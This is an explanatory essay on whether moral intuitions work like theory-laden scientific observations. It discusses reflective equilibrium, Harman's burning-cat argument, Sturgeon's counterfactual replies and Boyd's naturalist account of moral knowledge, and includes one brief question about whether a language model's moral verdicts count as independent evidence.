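# Moral intuitions as theory-laden observations in naturalist moral epistemology

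## Moral intuitions, observations and reflective equilibrium

Moral epistemology studies how people could know, or have good reason to believe, that an act is right or wrong. Naturalist moral realists such as Richard Boyd and David Brink hold that moral facts are part of the natural world and that people learn about them much as scientists learn about other facts, by adjusting theories and particular judgments to fit one another. These particular judgments usually start as moral intuitions, which are moral judgments about cases that a person makes without conscious inference. For example, someone who hears that a nurse stole a patient's painkillers may think at once that this was wrong. A common summary of the naturalists' view is that intuitions play the same role in ethics as observations do in science.

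### Testing a moral theory against a case

A surgeon has five patients who will each die without a transplant. A sixth patient, in hospital for a routine check, has organs that would save all five. Should the surgeon kill the sixth?

According to a simple form of utilitarianism, a person ought always to do whatever produces the greatest total well-being. Because five lives outweigh one, the theory seems to imply that the surgeon ought to kill one person to save five. Most people who hear the story judge that the surgeon must not. This judgment counts against the theory, roughly as a failed prediction counts against a theory in physics.

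The intuition that a surgeon should not kill one patient to save others with the organs does not by itself refute utilitarianism, just as a conflicting observation does not by itself refute a theory in physics. Utilitarianism implies that the surgeon should kill the patient only if we add auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions needed to draw a testable consequence from a theory. Here they include the assumptions that the transplants will work, that nobody will find out, and that patients will not start to avoid hospitals. A utilitarian can deny one of these and conclude that killing would not maximise well-being. Whoever presents the case can stipulate that they are all true, but the case then becomes less like the situations in which people learned to judge surgeons.

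A utilitarian can also accept the implication and give up the judgment ("biting the bullet"), or change the principle. In *Methodology*, a chapter on how to argue in bioethics, DeGrazia and Millum illustrate the difference between a good change and a bad one. They start with the principle that people act involuntarily whenever something external causes them to act. The principle fails for someone who agrees to tutor for a fair wage, because the offer caused the agreement but the agreement was surely voluntary. Adding "unless they want a tutoring job" fixes that one case but yields almost nothing new to test. A better repair restricts the principle to external causes that the person does not endorse, which can be tested against many other cases. DeGrazia and Millum add that a finite set of judgments, like a finite set of measurements, always fits more than one theory, so the choice between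 theories must depend partly on simplicity and scope.

### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

Some judgments deserve more weight than others, and the political philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of which ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971), he sets aside judgments that people make with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He calls the rest considered moral judgments, which people make in conditions that favour good judgment, with the ability, opportunity and desire to get the answer right.

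*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, raises two objections to the filter: people may recognize gross wrongs better when outraged than when calm, and discarding self-interested judgments puts egoism, the theory that people ought to serve their own interests, at an unfair disadvantage.

Considered judgments and intuitions overlap but are not the same. The verdict on the surgeon is typically both. But a juror may reach a considered judgment through slow reasoning rather than intuition, and a frightened person may have an intuition that meets none of Rawls's conditions for considered judgments. Considered judgments can also be quite general, like the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust.

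Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, insists that Rawls used "reflective equilibrium" to name a state in which a person's principles and judgments agree and the person knows which principles the judgments follow from. Most philosophers now also use the name for the method of reaching that state. A person collects considered judgments, proposes principles that would account for them, looks for conflicts, revises whichever side seems weaker, and repeats. Any judgment may be given up, since even the firmest are only provisional fixed points. Rawls did not think the procedure was unique to ethics, and in a footnote he pointed to Nelson Goodman's earlier account of how people justify rules of deductive and inductive inference through the same mutual adjustment.

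How much reflective equilibrium can change a person's mind depends on which principles and arguments they consider. In narrow reflective equilibrium, people consider only principles that more or less match their existing judgments, and smooth out a few irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, they consider every principle they might plausibly come to accept, along with the philosophical arguments for each, and their sense of justice may change radically. Rawls thought the wide kind was the one that matters for moral philosophy, but doubted that anyone ever reaches it.

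Norman Daniels, whose papers made the distinction standard, described wide equilibrium as a fit among considered moral judgments, moral principles, and background theories about such things as what a person is or what morality does for a society. Mikhail argues that this account departs from what Rawls meant. Daniels also added an independence constraint, which requires the background theories to draw at least part of their support from judgments other than those the principles were designed to fit.

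The surgeon case shows why independent support matters. Suppose someone defends a rule against killing with a theory of persons on which one person's gain can never cancel another's loss. If the theory has independent support, say from work on what makes someone the same person over time, it lends some of that support to the rule. But if the defender's only ground for the theory is that the surgeon must not kill, the rule has no more support than it had before.

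### What the judgments are supposed to be about

Rawls wrote that principles can be checked against "a definite if limited class of facts", namely our considered judgments in reflective equilibrium. He introduced this idea as part of a theory of the moral sentiments, modelled on grammar, although it sounds like the claim that judgments are the observations of ethics. A linguist tests a proposed grammar of English against what native speakers accept as well formed. Speakers make slips, but it makes little sense to suppose that all of them, on reflection, are wrong about English. If a moral theory likewise describes people's sense of justice, their judgments are obviously data for it, much as answers to a questionnaire are data for a psychologist.

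*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) defines moral realism by three claims: moral statements are true or false, at least approximately; their truth is largely independent of our moral opinions and theories; and ordinary moral reasoning, together with ordinary factual reasoning, is in many circumstances a reliable way to reach moral knowledge. Naturalist moral realism adds that moral facts are natural facts, open to empirical study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* mentions the possibility that they are extremely complex empirical facts, in which case moral disputes might persist for the same reasons as disputes over hard scientific questions.

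On this view, everyone could condemn the surgeon, calmly and after long reflection, and still be mistaken. The judgments have to be evidence of something beyond themselves, and a realist has to explain why they are.

Two general theories of justification bear on what that account could look like. Both address the problem that if every belief needs support from another, the chain of support seems never to end. Foundationalism ends the chain with beliefs that have some justification that doesn't come from other beliefs. Coherentism holds that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the believer's other beliefs, so support runs through a network with no bottom layer. A foundationalist might say that the judgment about the surgeon carries some weight simply because a careful person finds it compelling. A coherentist would want it to fit with principles, psychology, and beliefs about when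 people judge well.

Most philosophers, including Brink, read reflective equilibrium as coherentist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* also sets out a case for reading it as a modest foundationalism, since no principle influences the outcome unless the person's own judgments favour it. In a paper reprinted in *Justice and Justification* (1996), Daniels defended the method against the charge that it is intuitionism in disguise, a way of treating gut convictions as insight. Richard Brandt had made a closely related complaint, writing that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's strong initial confidence in a moral belief goes with the belief's credibility.

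### Theory-laden observation

Brandt's complaint seems to mark a sharp difference between ethics and science, since scientists begin with observations, which surely have a claim on belief that hunches about surgeons lack. Around the middle of the twentieth century, however, philosophers and historians of science began to argue that observation itself depends partly on theory.

The phrase "theory-laden" comes from Norwood Russell Hanson. In *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, Hanson (1965) imagines two astronomers on a hill at dawn. Tycho Brahe believes that the sun circles the earth, and Johannes Kepler believes that the sun stands still and the earth turns. The same light reaches their eyes, and their drawings of the scene would match. Yet Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon roll away from it. Hanson argued against saying that both men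 see the same thing and interpret it differently, because nobody can catch the interpreting as it happens. A historian may be halfway through interpreting a war, but someone who glances at a passing bicycle is never halfway through interpreting it as a bicycle. The idea is older than Hanson's phrase. He quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem on a laboratory where a visitor sees an iron bar swing with a mirror attached, while the experimenter is measuring electrical resistance.

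The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gives a real case in the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View* (Kuhn 1962). Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers saw a star on at least seventeen occasions in places where we now think Uranus must have been. One of the best of these observers saw it on four successive nights in 1769 and did not notice that it moved. Twelve years later, William Herschel saw it through a much better telescope of his own making and noticed that it showed a disk, which stars do not normally do. After further observation he found that it moved, and he announced a comet. Several months later, after attempts to fit a comet's orbit had failed, another astronomer, Lexell, suggested that it was a planet. The available categories had been star and comet, and for ninety years observers had classed the object as a star.

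The Uranus example shows how theory can affect the content of an observation, meaning what the observer takes himself to see. Theory also affects an observation's weight as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a doctor who reads a patient's temperature from a thermometer. The doctor relies on claims about how such instruments respond to heat. He may never have thought about those claims, but if they are false, the reading supports nothing. A judgment is theory-laden, then, if its content or its evidential weight depends on theories the observer already accepts.

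Few philosophers of science now find this alarming in itself. If the theories behind an observation are correct, they do no harm, and without them a recorded number would mean nothing. A theory would do harm if it guaranteed its own confirmation. Robert Millikan planned his measurements of the electron's charge on the assumption that charge comes in equal units, but his experiment could still have shown that it does not. Similarly, although Herschel called his object a comet, it went on moving along a path that no comet would take.

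Sometimes the check fails, and scientists can find that out. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory reported faint flashes on a screen, which Pettersson took as signs that certain elements were disintegrating. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw no such flashes from these elements. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson and secretly altered the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen for part of the time. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate either way.

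### The comparison under pressure

People's intuitions reflect their upbringing, their culture and the moral theories they already hold. Boyd lists this first among the challenges a moral realist must meet, then raises a harder one about reflective equilibrium. People who use this method start from their moral presuppositions and negotiate among them. The realist must explain how a procedure so dependent on what people already think could discover moral facts, when it seems so well suited to constructing a code from inherited opinion.

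Hanson's and Kuhn's accounts of observation rule out the quick version of this argument, which dismisses an intuition just because it has a history. Herschel's observations also reflected training and prior theory, and astronomers used them to discover a planet. The critic has to show that the theories behind an intuition are badly wrong, or that intuitions could never reveal the error. The surgeon case gives the realist a little support on the last point, because many convinced utilitarians are inclined to judge that the surgeon must not kill, against their own theory. This suggests that intuitions do not simply reflect the principles a person professes, though they may still reflect the principles of whoever raised that person.

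Some defenders of the parallel between ethics and science reject the claim that intuitions are the observations of ethics. Boyd, for example, compares intuitions to the trained judgments of experts instead.

Two ideas from the theory of evidence make the dispute more exact. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a blood test comes back positive for 90 of every 100 people who have an infection and for 9 of every 100 who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/9, or 10. To use it, multiply:

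odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A doctor who put the odds of infection at 1 to 9 before the test should put them at 10 to 9 afterwards, slightly better than even. Chadwick's trick showed that the ratio for the reported flashes was close to 1. The assistants would have reported them whether or not there were particles, so their reports did not change the odds.

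The same reasoning applies to the surgeon's case. If people with an ordinary upbringing would condemn the killing whether or not it was wrong, the likelihood ratio of their verdict is 1, however confident they are. For the ratio to be higher, the wrongness of such killings, or whatever natural facts make them wrong, must have influenced what parents teach and children come to feel. Naturalists think it has, while their opponents think the teaching alone explains the feeling.

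The other idea is independence. Whether a million people who condemn the surgeon are better evidence than one depends on how independent their judgments are. New evidence is independent of earlier evidence when their errors have different sources. If a laboratory follows the first blood test with a different kind of test on a fresh sample, also with a ratio of 10, the two results together have a ratio of 10 × 10 = 100. If it repeats the first test on the same tube, and the tube carries the wrong patient's name, the second result repeats the mistake. This is why scientists who work with heavily theory-laden data look for independent lines of evidence. The judgments of a million people from one moral tradition may be more like repeated tests on the same tube than like independent tests.

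A language model, a computer program that generates text, will also produce text condemning the surgeon if asked. It learned to do so from a vast amount of human writing, and usually from people's ratings of its answers. Does this output add to the evidence about the surgeon, or only repeat what human judgments had already supplied?

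## Harman's burning cat and whether moral facts explain moral judgments

Long before anyone could ask a similar question about language models, philosophers asked whether a person's condemnation of the surgeon is evidence about right and wrong or only about that person. Gilbert Harman (1977) argued in *Ethics and Observation* that it seems to be evidence only about the person.

Harman himself used the surgeon's case, alongside an easier one. A doctor in an emergency room can save one badly injured patient by devoting everything to him, or save five others by letting him die. Most people accept the answer that the principle "five lives outweigh one" gives in the emergency room, but reject the answer it gives in the surgeon's case. These comparisons only test the principle against our feelings about imagined examples. Physicists do thought experiments too, but they can also run experiments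 in the laboratory. Harman wanted to know whether anyone can test a moral principle "out in the world".

### The cat and the proton

In Harman's example, you round a corner and see children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman compared this with a physicist looking into a cloud chamber, a sealed container of vapour in which a fast charged particle leaves a visible trail. She sees a trail and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton."

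Harman granted that both judgments are observations, which he defined as opinions that come directly from perception, without conscious reasoning. He agreed that both are theory-laden. The physicist has to know some physics, and you have to know something about animals, childhood and fire even to see that children are burning a cat. Harman also accepted that people test moral principles against moral observations, and may give up either when the two conflict.

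The two judgments differ in how we explain them. To explain why the physicist thought "proton", it is reasonable to assume that a proton went by. The proton made the trail, the trail reflected light into her eye, and her training led her to identify it as a proton's. If her training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. To explain why you thought "wrong", we may have to assume that the children really were burning a cat and that you have principles or feelings that condemn cruelty. We do not seem to need to assume that burning the cat really was wrong.

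Harman described this as a break in a chain of explanation, which the bar marks in the second line:

physical theory → proton → vapour trail → the physicist's judgment

moral principle → wrongness of the act | the act → your judgment

A principle against cruelty may explain why burning the cat is wrong. But the wrongness does not seem to make the children act, and it has no effect on your eyes. Harman argued that even if the children burned the cat precisely because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, and a false belief would have had the same effect.

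Harman also considered whether ethics might be more like mathematics, since nobody perceives the number 12 either. But physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so successful explanations in physics indirectly support mathematics. He could find no observations whose explanations relied on moral assumptions in the same way.

Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. We have evidence for facts about the average American, even though they do not explain any observation of a particular American, because we can define them in terms of facts about individual Americans. Moral facts might similarly consist of facts about people's interests and social roles, but nobody could say precisely how. Colours are as hard to define in physical terms, but we still mention them in explanations, as when we say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman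 saw no similar use for actual rightness or wrongness in explaining moral judgments. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, points out that Harman was not a moral sceptic and that later in his own book he proposed a way of reducing moral facts to other facts.

### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Nicholas Sturgeon, like Brink and on most accounts Boyd, is one of the naturalists called the Cornell realists. In *Moral Explanations* (1985), he proposed a test of whether an assumption matters to an explanation, and he returned to the dispute in *Moral Explanations Defended* (2006). According to the test, if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been true even if the assumption had been false. Suppose a driver in a red hat skids on an icy road. The hat is irrelevant to explaining the skid, because she would have skidded without it, but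 she would not have skidded without the ice. Claims about what would have happened if things had been different are called counterfactuals.

In the cat case, the test is whether you would still have thought the children's act wrong if it had not been wrong. On an ordinary moral outlook, the act was wrong because it was intense and pointless cruelty to an innocent victim. For it not to have been wrong, the children would have had to do something else, such as pour water on the cat to wash its fur. You probably would not have thought that was wrong. So you would not have made the same judgment either way, and the wrongness of the act seems relevant to your judgment after all.

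Some people's moral judgments don't vary with right and wrong. The MIT OpenCourseWare materials for *24.231 Ethics* include the example of an observer who hates children and thinks that any child having fun must be up to no good. This person would condemn the children whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of burning the cat doesn't help explain the judgment. Whether someone's judgments vary with right and wrong is usually an empirical question about that person.

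Sturgeon also explained the rise of the anti-slavery movement partly by how bad slavery was, but his two best-known examples start with a person's character. He argued that Hitler's moral depravity explains some of his actions. Without it, Hitler would never have ordered the murder of Europe's Jews, and we would probably think better of him. On this account, his depravity helped cause his actions, and learning of those actions led us to believe he was depraved.

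The other well-known example concerns the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. A naval officer, Passed Midshipman Woodworth, was supposed to lead a rescue. He spent his time arranging his own comforts, and many people died who might have been saved. The historian Bernard DeVoto concluded that Woodworth was "just no damned good". Sturgeon thought Woodworth's bad character was a good explanation of both the deaths and DeVoto's opinion, which was based on Woodworth's conduct.

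A defender of Harman will say that Woodworth's personality explains everything, so calling him a bad person adds nothing. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), a page of course notes, describes him as vain, indecisive, unwilling to follow through on commitments and indifferent to the people he was supposed to help. On Sturgeon's view, being no damned good consisted, in Woodworth's case, in having those traits. The notes compare this with the claim that water is H₂O, which chemists discovered and which could have turned out false.

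Cline reports Brian Leiter's blunter complaint that explaining Hitler's crimes by his depravity only restates what we wanted to explain. This would be fair if "depraved" meant only "did those things". But depravity is a lasting state of character, so someone who recognized it in 1933 would have had reason to expect crimes that had not happened yet.

### Whether the proton goes too

Harman's supporters can object that Sturgeon changed the wrong thing. If the petrol, the flames and the cat were all the same, and the only difference was that burning the cat was not wrong, you would still have condemned it. Sturgeon granted this, but asked for the same test to be applied to the physicist. If the vapour trail and her training were the same, and the only difference was that something other than a proton made the trail, she would still have thought it was a proton.

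| | If we trust the observer's background theory | If we suppose the theory badly mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| The cat | Without wrongness, no cruelty, so no judgment of "wrong" | Same cruelty, same judgment |
| The proton | Without a proton, no trail, so no judgment of "proton" | Same trail, same judgment |

The two cases are alike in each column. Harman gets his contrast only if he trusts the physicist's theory but not the moral observer's. Sturgeon adds that if we accept only the explanations least likely to be mistaken, we lose both the wrongness and the proton, but we can keep both if we fit the judgment into a broader picture of the world that we have reason to accept.

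Likelihood ratios help show what the two columns measure. Suppose an observer says "wrong" in 90 of every 100 scenes where someone tortures an animal for fun, and in 3 of every 100 where someone does something harmless. If such torture is wrong and the harmless acts are not, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 90/3, or 30, in favour of the claim that the act she is judging is wrong. This corresponds to the first column. The second column concerns the principle that torturing animals for fun is wrong. Suppose everything else about the world, including her upbringing, would be the same whether the principle was true or false. She would then condemn the torture in 90 of every 100 scenes either way, so the ratio is 1 and her verdict is no evidence for the principle.

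The ratio for the physicist's theory would also be 1 if its only rival were a theory on which something else makes exactly the same trails. But physicists usually have rival theories that predict something different. An electron's trail, for instance, should bend the opposite way in a magnetic field. Physicists can therefore test parts of their background theory, though they always rely on other parts to do it.

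For moral observation to work like this, moral theories would also have to lead us to expect different things. Sturgeon thinks they do, once we combine one moral claim with others. The claim that Hitler was a decent man, together with the claim that no decent man orders mass murder, implies that Hitler gave no such order. He did, so the two claims can't both be true. Someone could keep the first claim by dropping the second, but a physicist can also save a hypothesis by giving up an auxiliary one.

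### What the counterfactual assumes

Nick Zangwill (2006), in *Moral Epistemology and the Because Constraint*, distrusts the counterfactuals altogether. Sturgeon had written that we would not all have believed Hitler depraved if he hadn't been. Zangwill asks who "we" are, and whether "we" includes Germans of the pre-war years, since what people would have judged depends on the moral commitments they already had. He adds that a counterfactual can be true without describing a causal relation. Barometers do not cause storms, yet if a barometer had not fallen, there might have been no storm.

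The test relies on prior commitments, which limits what it can prove. For example, a villager who believes in witchcraft might see a cow sicken and judge at once that someone has bewitched it. According to her theory, cows sicken like that only when bewitched, so if nobody had bewitched this one, it would have been healthy and she would not have made the judgment. Her judgment passes the test because the test relies on her theory, so the result gives an outsider no reason to believe in witches.

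Sturgeon can accept this. He agrees that a thorough moral sceptic will reject moral explanations, much as a convinced atheist rejects explanations that appeal to God. He disputes Harman's claim to have found a problem for ethics that does not assume that our moral views are false. Sturgeon seems to be right about this, since the burning cat and the proton do not differ in the way that Harman first suggested. But he has shown only that people who already trust their moral outlook can consistently count their moral judgments as evidence, and he has not given anyone else a reason to trust that outlook.

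### Whether moral properties do any work

Sturgeon's treatment of the cat relied on the idea that moral properties supervene on natural ones, meaning that no two things can differ morally unless they also differ in their natural properties. So the children's act could not have differed morally without differing in some other way. Several critics have used supervenience against him.

In one of Judith Jarvis Thomson's examples, Alice keeps her word and gives Bert a banana, although this is a great sacrifice for her and she could have got away with not doing it. Charles comes to believe that she acted justly. Her keeping her word in those conditions seems to explain his belief completely, so that the justice of the act adds nothing to the explanation. This is called the exclusion argument in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Its conclusion is that moral properties, if there are any, are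 epiphenomenal, meaning that they depend on things that have effects but have none themselves.

Sturgeon replies that the same argument would show that pain never makes anyone wince. Most philosophers who think that pain depends on physical states of the brain also think that those states are enough to make a person wince, but few of them conclude that pain never does. Anyone who denies that justice has effects but accepts that pain does has to explain the difference.

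Warren Quinn and Robert Audi argue that we usually do not know which brain states underlie a pain, but we nearly always base a moral verdict on features of the case that we can name. We can therefore cite those features instead of the moral property in any explanation. Sturgeon doubts that this difference in our knowledge has any bearing on causation. If scientists discovered which brain state underlies a headache, headaches would still cause people to take aspirin.

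He also doubts that we can always make the replacement. If we explain your reaction to the children by their pointless cruelty to an innocent victim, we are still using moral terms, because "pointless" here means roughly that nothing could justify the act, and "innocent" means that the victim did nothing to deserve it. Audi suggests that instead of blaming a revolution on injustice, we could say that soldiers occupied farmland, cleared the streets at night and clubbed people who were not protesting. But soldiers might occupy farmland as part of a just land reform, and we would probably need moral words again to rule that out. This makes the critics' programme look much harder than it first seemed, although it does not show that it must fail.

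Cline objects on different grounds. Philosophers distinguish thin moral terms, such as "good" and "wrong", from thick ones, such as "cruel" and "honest", which also describe what a thing is like. The most convincing moral explanations use thick terms. "Honesty engenders trust", for example, is hard to deny. "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize" is less informative than the same sentence with "selfless charity" in place of "goodness", since many good people have won nothing. Cline adopts Pekka Väyrynen's view that thick terms are descriptive and that the praise or blame comes from what speakers and listeners already think about the thing described. If so, honesty can explain trust without appeal to a specifically moral property.

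Väyrynen's view is controversial, as Cline acknowledges. If it is right, the Cornell realists would have to give up either their best explanations or their denial that moral properties are identical to properties we can describe in non-moral terms. Giving up the denial would mean losing a distinctive position, but they could still accept moral observation. If the wrongness of burning the cat is identical to some natural feature of the act, and that feature affects what observers think, then wrongness affects what observers think. The naturalist still has to say which feature it is, which was Harman's original complaint.

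### Whether moral facts must explain anything

Even if moral facts explained nothing outside ethics, we might still know them. Sturgeon himself says that moral scepticism would not follow automatically, because people might have other grounds for their moral beliefs. Zangwill accepts that Woodworth's badness could cause deaths and that Hitler's depravity helps explain his actions, but he denies that moral facts ever cause our beliefs about them. He warns against assuming that all knowledge depends on causal contact, since mathematical knowledge apparently does not, and moral knowledge may also be a priori, or independent of experience.

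Sturgeon finds it odd that Hitler's depravity could shape world history but play no part in something as small as someone's opinion of him. He compares Zangwill's position with Joseph Horowitz's book about the conductor Arturo Toscanini. Horowitz held that Toscanini was a great conductor, but that much of the American public believed this because of skilled promotion, a hunger for Old World culture and his well-publicized opposition to fascism, not because of his greatness. Horowitz needed a great deal of historical evidence to make this case about one man. If Zangwill is right, evaluative facts never explain evaluative beliefs, so Horowitz could have ruled out Toscanini's greatness as an explanation without that evidence.

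The demand for explanation also assumes that an observation supports only what helps to explain it. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, rejects this assumption and argues that experience can confirm moral claims even if moral facts have no effects. Dark clouds this morning are evidence of rain this afternoon, even though the rain does not explain the clouds. Similarly, the cat's screams may be evidence that the children are doing wrong, even if the wrongness does not explain the screams. But the screams can be evidence of this only to someone who already believes that causing such pain for fun is wrong, just as the clouds are evidence of rain only to someone who knows something about weather.

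Elizabeth Tropman goes further and calls the demand inappropriate. She argues that if Charles's belief that Alice acted justly has no credibility to begin with, explaining it by the justice of Alice's act cannot give us moral knowledge. In her view, the demand takes for granted the credibility it is supposed to test. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, disagrees. He distinguishes the fact that Charles holds the belief from the fact it is meant to describe, that Alice acted justly, and points out that Harman's demand concerns only the first. We can look for the cause of a belief without assuming that the belief is credible. Chadwick did so when he asked why Pettersson's assistants reported flashes, and found that the particles had little to do with their reports.

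Harman's question is therefore fair, but a negative answer would not by itself rule out moral knowledge. It would be a bigger problem for naturalists such as Boyd and Brink than for someone who thinks we know moral truths as we know arithmetic. If moral facts are natural facts that people learn about from experience, it would be very strange if they never influenced what anyone believed.

Sturgeon and Zangwill agree that experience can teach moral lessons only to someone who already has a good deal of moral knowledge, or at least many moral beliefs. A person with no moral views would see the burning cat and learn nothing about right and wrong. Sturgeon thinks people may start with no moral knowledge, only a wide range of moral opinions, some of them false, and that it does not much matter how they got them. They then refine these opinions through reflective equilibrium. If the initial opinions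 were close enough to the truth, in the right ways, refining them brings them closer, and at some point the method becomes reliable enough for its true results to count as knowledge.

He gives the same answer for physics, where nobody can recognize a proton without already knowing a lot of physics. In both subjects, everything depends on whether the opinions people started with were close enough to the truth.

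## Early chemistry and Boyd's argument for moral knowledge

The history of chemistry shows that badly mistaken opinions can still be close enough to the truth to improve on. In the seventeenth century, some chemists believed that every substance consists of tiny, stable particles, which they called corpuscles. They were right that the properties of the particles determine how a substance behaves, but Boyd thinks they were wrong about almost everything else. Robert Boyle, for example, thought that corpuscles differed only in size, shape and motion, and that chemists might therefore turn one metal into another. Later chemists could correct such mistakes and keep the central idea. An older tradition, which explained chemical change by something like life or spirit in matter, gave them nothing comparable to build on.

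Boyd argues that people may have acquired moral knowledge in much the same way.

### How a method that depends on theory can be reliable

Boyd thinks that rational method in chemistry began with the corpuscular theory, which holds that matter consists of particles. Without a roughly true theory, chemists had no good way to tell which experiments were worth doing or what the results meant. He finds that scientists in every field likewise rely on theories they already accept when they choose problems, design experiments and decide which new hypotheses to take seriously.

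Boyd's main example is measurement. Scientists often change how they measure something because their theories have changed. For instance, a chemist who learns that glass expands when heated will correct the readings of a glass thermometer, and may then learn something new about heat from the better readings. Boyd argues that adjusting instruments to fit theories makes the instruments work better because the theories are approximately true. This improvement would be hard to explain if theories were only useful conventions. Approximately true theories make the methods that rely on them roughly reliable, so scientists can use those methods to improve the theories, and then use the improved theories to improve the methods.

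The same reasoning applies to hunches about which hypotheses are plausible. A hypothesis usually seems plausible to scientists because it resembles theories they already accept. This resemblance is some evidence for the hypothesis if those theories are roughly true, but none if they are badly wrong. Boyd therefore thinks scientists discover facts because they depend on theory, not in spite of it, as long as their theories are close enough to the truth.

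Boyd acknowledges that this account of science is controversial. On his reading of Kuhn, scientists' theories largely constitute the reality they study, so the success of a method that depends on theory would not show that the theory describes an independent world.

### What reflective equilibrium needs in order to work

Boyd considers the worry that people who use reflective equilibrium only construct a moral code. He replies that the mutual adjustment of theory, method and observation in science "just is the method of reflective equilibrium". Scientists also begin with presuppositions, and they still make discoveries. So people who reason about morality in this way are not necessarily making it up.

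This reply removes an argument against moral realism without giving much of an argument for it. Astrologers, too, can adjust their rules and their readings of particular horoscopes to one another, and they learn nothing about the influence of the planets by doing so. According to Boyd, the method works in science because scientists started with roughly true theories, and because observation and measurement keep them in causal contact with the things they study. He lists five constraints that a realist account of ethics has to meet if it is to make a similar claim. A realist must be able to:

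1. explain how people came to start with moral beliefs that were close enough to the truth, in the right respects, for later reasoning to improve them;
2. say what plays the role in ethics that observation plays in science;
3. explain why people have to discover what goodness is and cannot settle it by convention;
4. show that goodness itself influences how people use the word "good", at least enough for moral knowledge to grow;
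5. explain why, given what moral terms refer to, some moral questions have no definite answer.

Boyd wants to show that moral realism is as credible as realism about science, not to prove that it is true. Chonabayashi (2012), in *A Defence of Metaphysical Ethical Naturalism*, builds a more ambitious argument from Boyd's suggestions. Its premise is that moral theories are empirically reliable even though people develop them using presuppositions, and it concludes that the existence of natural moral properties best explains this. Chonabayashi supports the premise mostly with thought experiments about how people could test and revise moral theories, and grants that a full defence would require real scientific research.

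### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Boyd offers a sample theory of goodness, which he calls homeostatic consequentialism, to show that a realist can meet the five constraints. Homeostasis is the process by which a system keeps itself stable, as a body keeps its temperature nearly constant. Consequentialists judge acts and policies by their results.

Health is one of Boyd's examples of the kind of property he has in mind. Healthy people tend to have sound hearts, good digestion and resistance to infection, and these go together partly because each helps to keep up the others. Nobody can define health with a short list of features that all and only healthy people have, and doctors have to find out which features it involves. Some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly unhealthy, and no amount of medical knowledge would settle every such case. Members of a biological species also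 share many features imperfectly, and evolutionary theory predicts populations halfway between one species and another.

Boyd thinks human goods form a cluster in the same way. People need food and medical care, but also love and friendship, cooperation, some control over their own lives, and art and play. When people pursue these goods in moderation, each tends to support the others. Someone with friends, for example, is more likely to get help when ill. Certain attitudes and institutions strengthen these connections, probably including mutual respect, democracy and easy access to education. Moral goodness consists of these goods and whatever holds them together. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it tends to promote these goods or maintain the conditions that unite them.

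The cluster belongs to a society as well as to an individual. Boyd claims that, in the right conditions, meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's. He compares moral practice to designing a car. Economy, comfort and durability conflict if a designer pushes any of them to an extreme, but a good designer balances them, and a good engineer finds ways to get more of each.

Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, classes this theory as utilitarian because only well-being counts in it, but Boyd calls it nonutilitarian. Unlike the simple utilitarianism that tells the surgeon to kill, it does not give a definite ranking of every possible act. Stipulating that nobody will ever find out about the killing removes one of the links that normally hold human goods together. Boyd thinks many of the contrived cases in philosophy have no definite answer, and the surgeon's case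 may be one of them.

If goodness is a cluster of this kind, that explains why people have to discover what it is and why some questions about it have no answer. To meet the fourth constraint, Boyd has to show that people have epistemic access to goodness, meaning that there are causal links that tend, over time, to make what they say about it true. He points out that we identify the moral words of an unfamiliar language by looking for the words its speakers use to discuss what helps and harms people. He also considers an objection from the Marxist tradition, that the interests of kings shaped sixteenth-century talk of the divine right of kings more than human well-being did. Boyd agrees, but argues that kings could gain from claiming a right only because people often used the language of rights to discuss the real needs of ordinary people. This seems correct, but it shows only that moral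 language has some connection with human needs. The connection might still be weaker than the influence of kings.

Much of this rests on optimism about human beings, as Boyd admits. He thinks that if moral realism is false, the most likely reason is that human goods do not support one another well enough. There might be two or more stable ways of life, each permanently neglecting some important need. Children raised in one would feel most strongly the needs it favoured, and philosophers would go on arguing without noticing that they had different ways of life in mind. We can find out whether this is so only by studying psychology and history.

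The theory also has an obvious gap, since Boyd's list contains only human needs. It does not explain why burning a cat is bad, unless we add the needs of animals or argue that cruelty to animals ends up harming people.

### Intuitions as trained judgments

Boyd mentions the idea that intuitions are the observations of ethics, a common summary of naturalism, only as part of an objection that a realist has to answer. When he considers what plays the role of observation in ethics, he replies "Observation". If goodness is a natural property, people can study it as they study other facts about human beings, by observing how they and others fare. Moral intuitions have a different role, and he writes that they "do not substitute for observations".

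Boyd compares moral intuitions with what physicists call physical intuition. An experienced physicist may see at once that a proposed experiment will fail, without being able to say exactly why. Her judgment resembles perception in that she does not consciously reason her way to it. But like a conclusion worked out on paper, it is reliable only if the theories she learned in her training are roughly true. Boyd calls such verdicts trained judgments. Lenman gives the example of a chemistry professor, whose hunches about a new chemical hypothesis are worth far more than Lenman's, which may in turn be worth a little more than a Stone Age hunter's. Yet even the professor cannot rest a theory on hunches forever, because it must eventually be tested by experiment.

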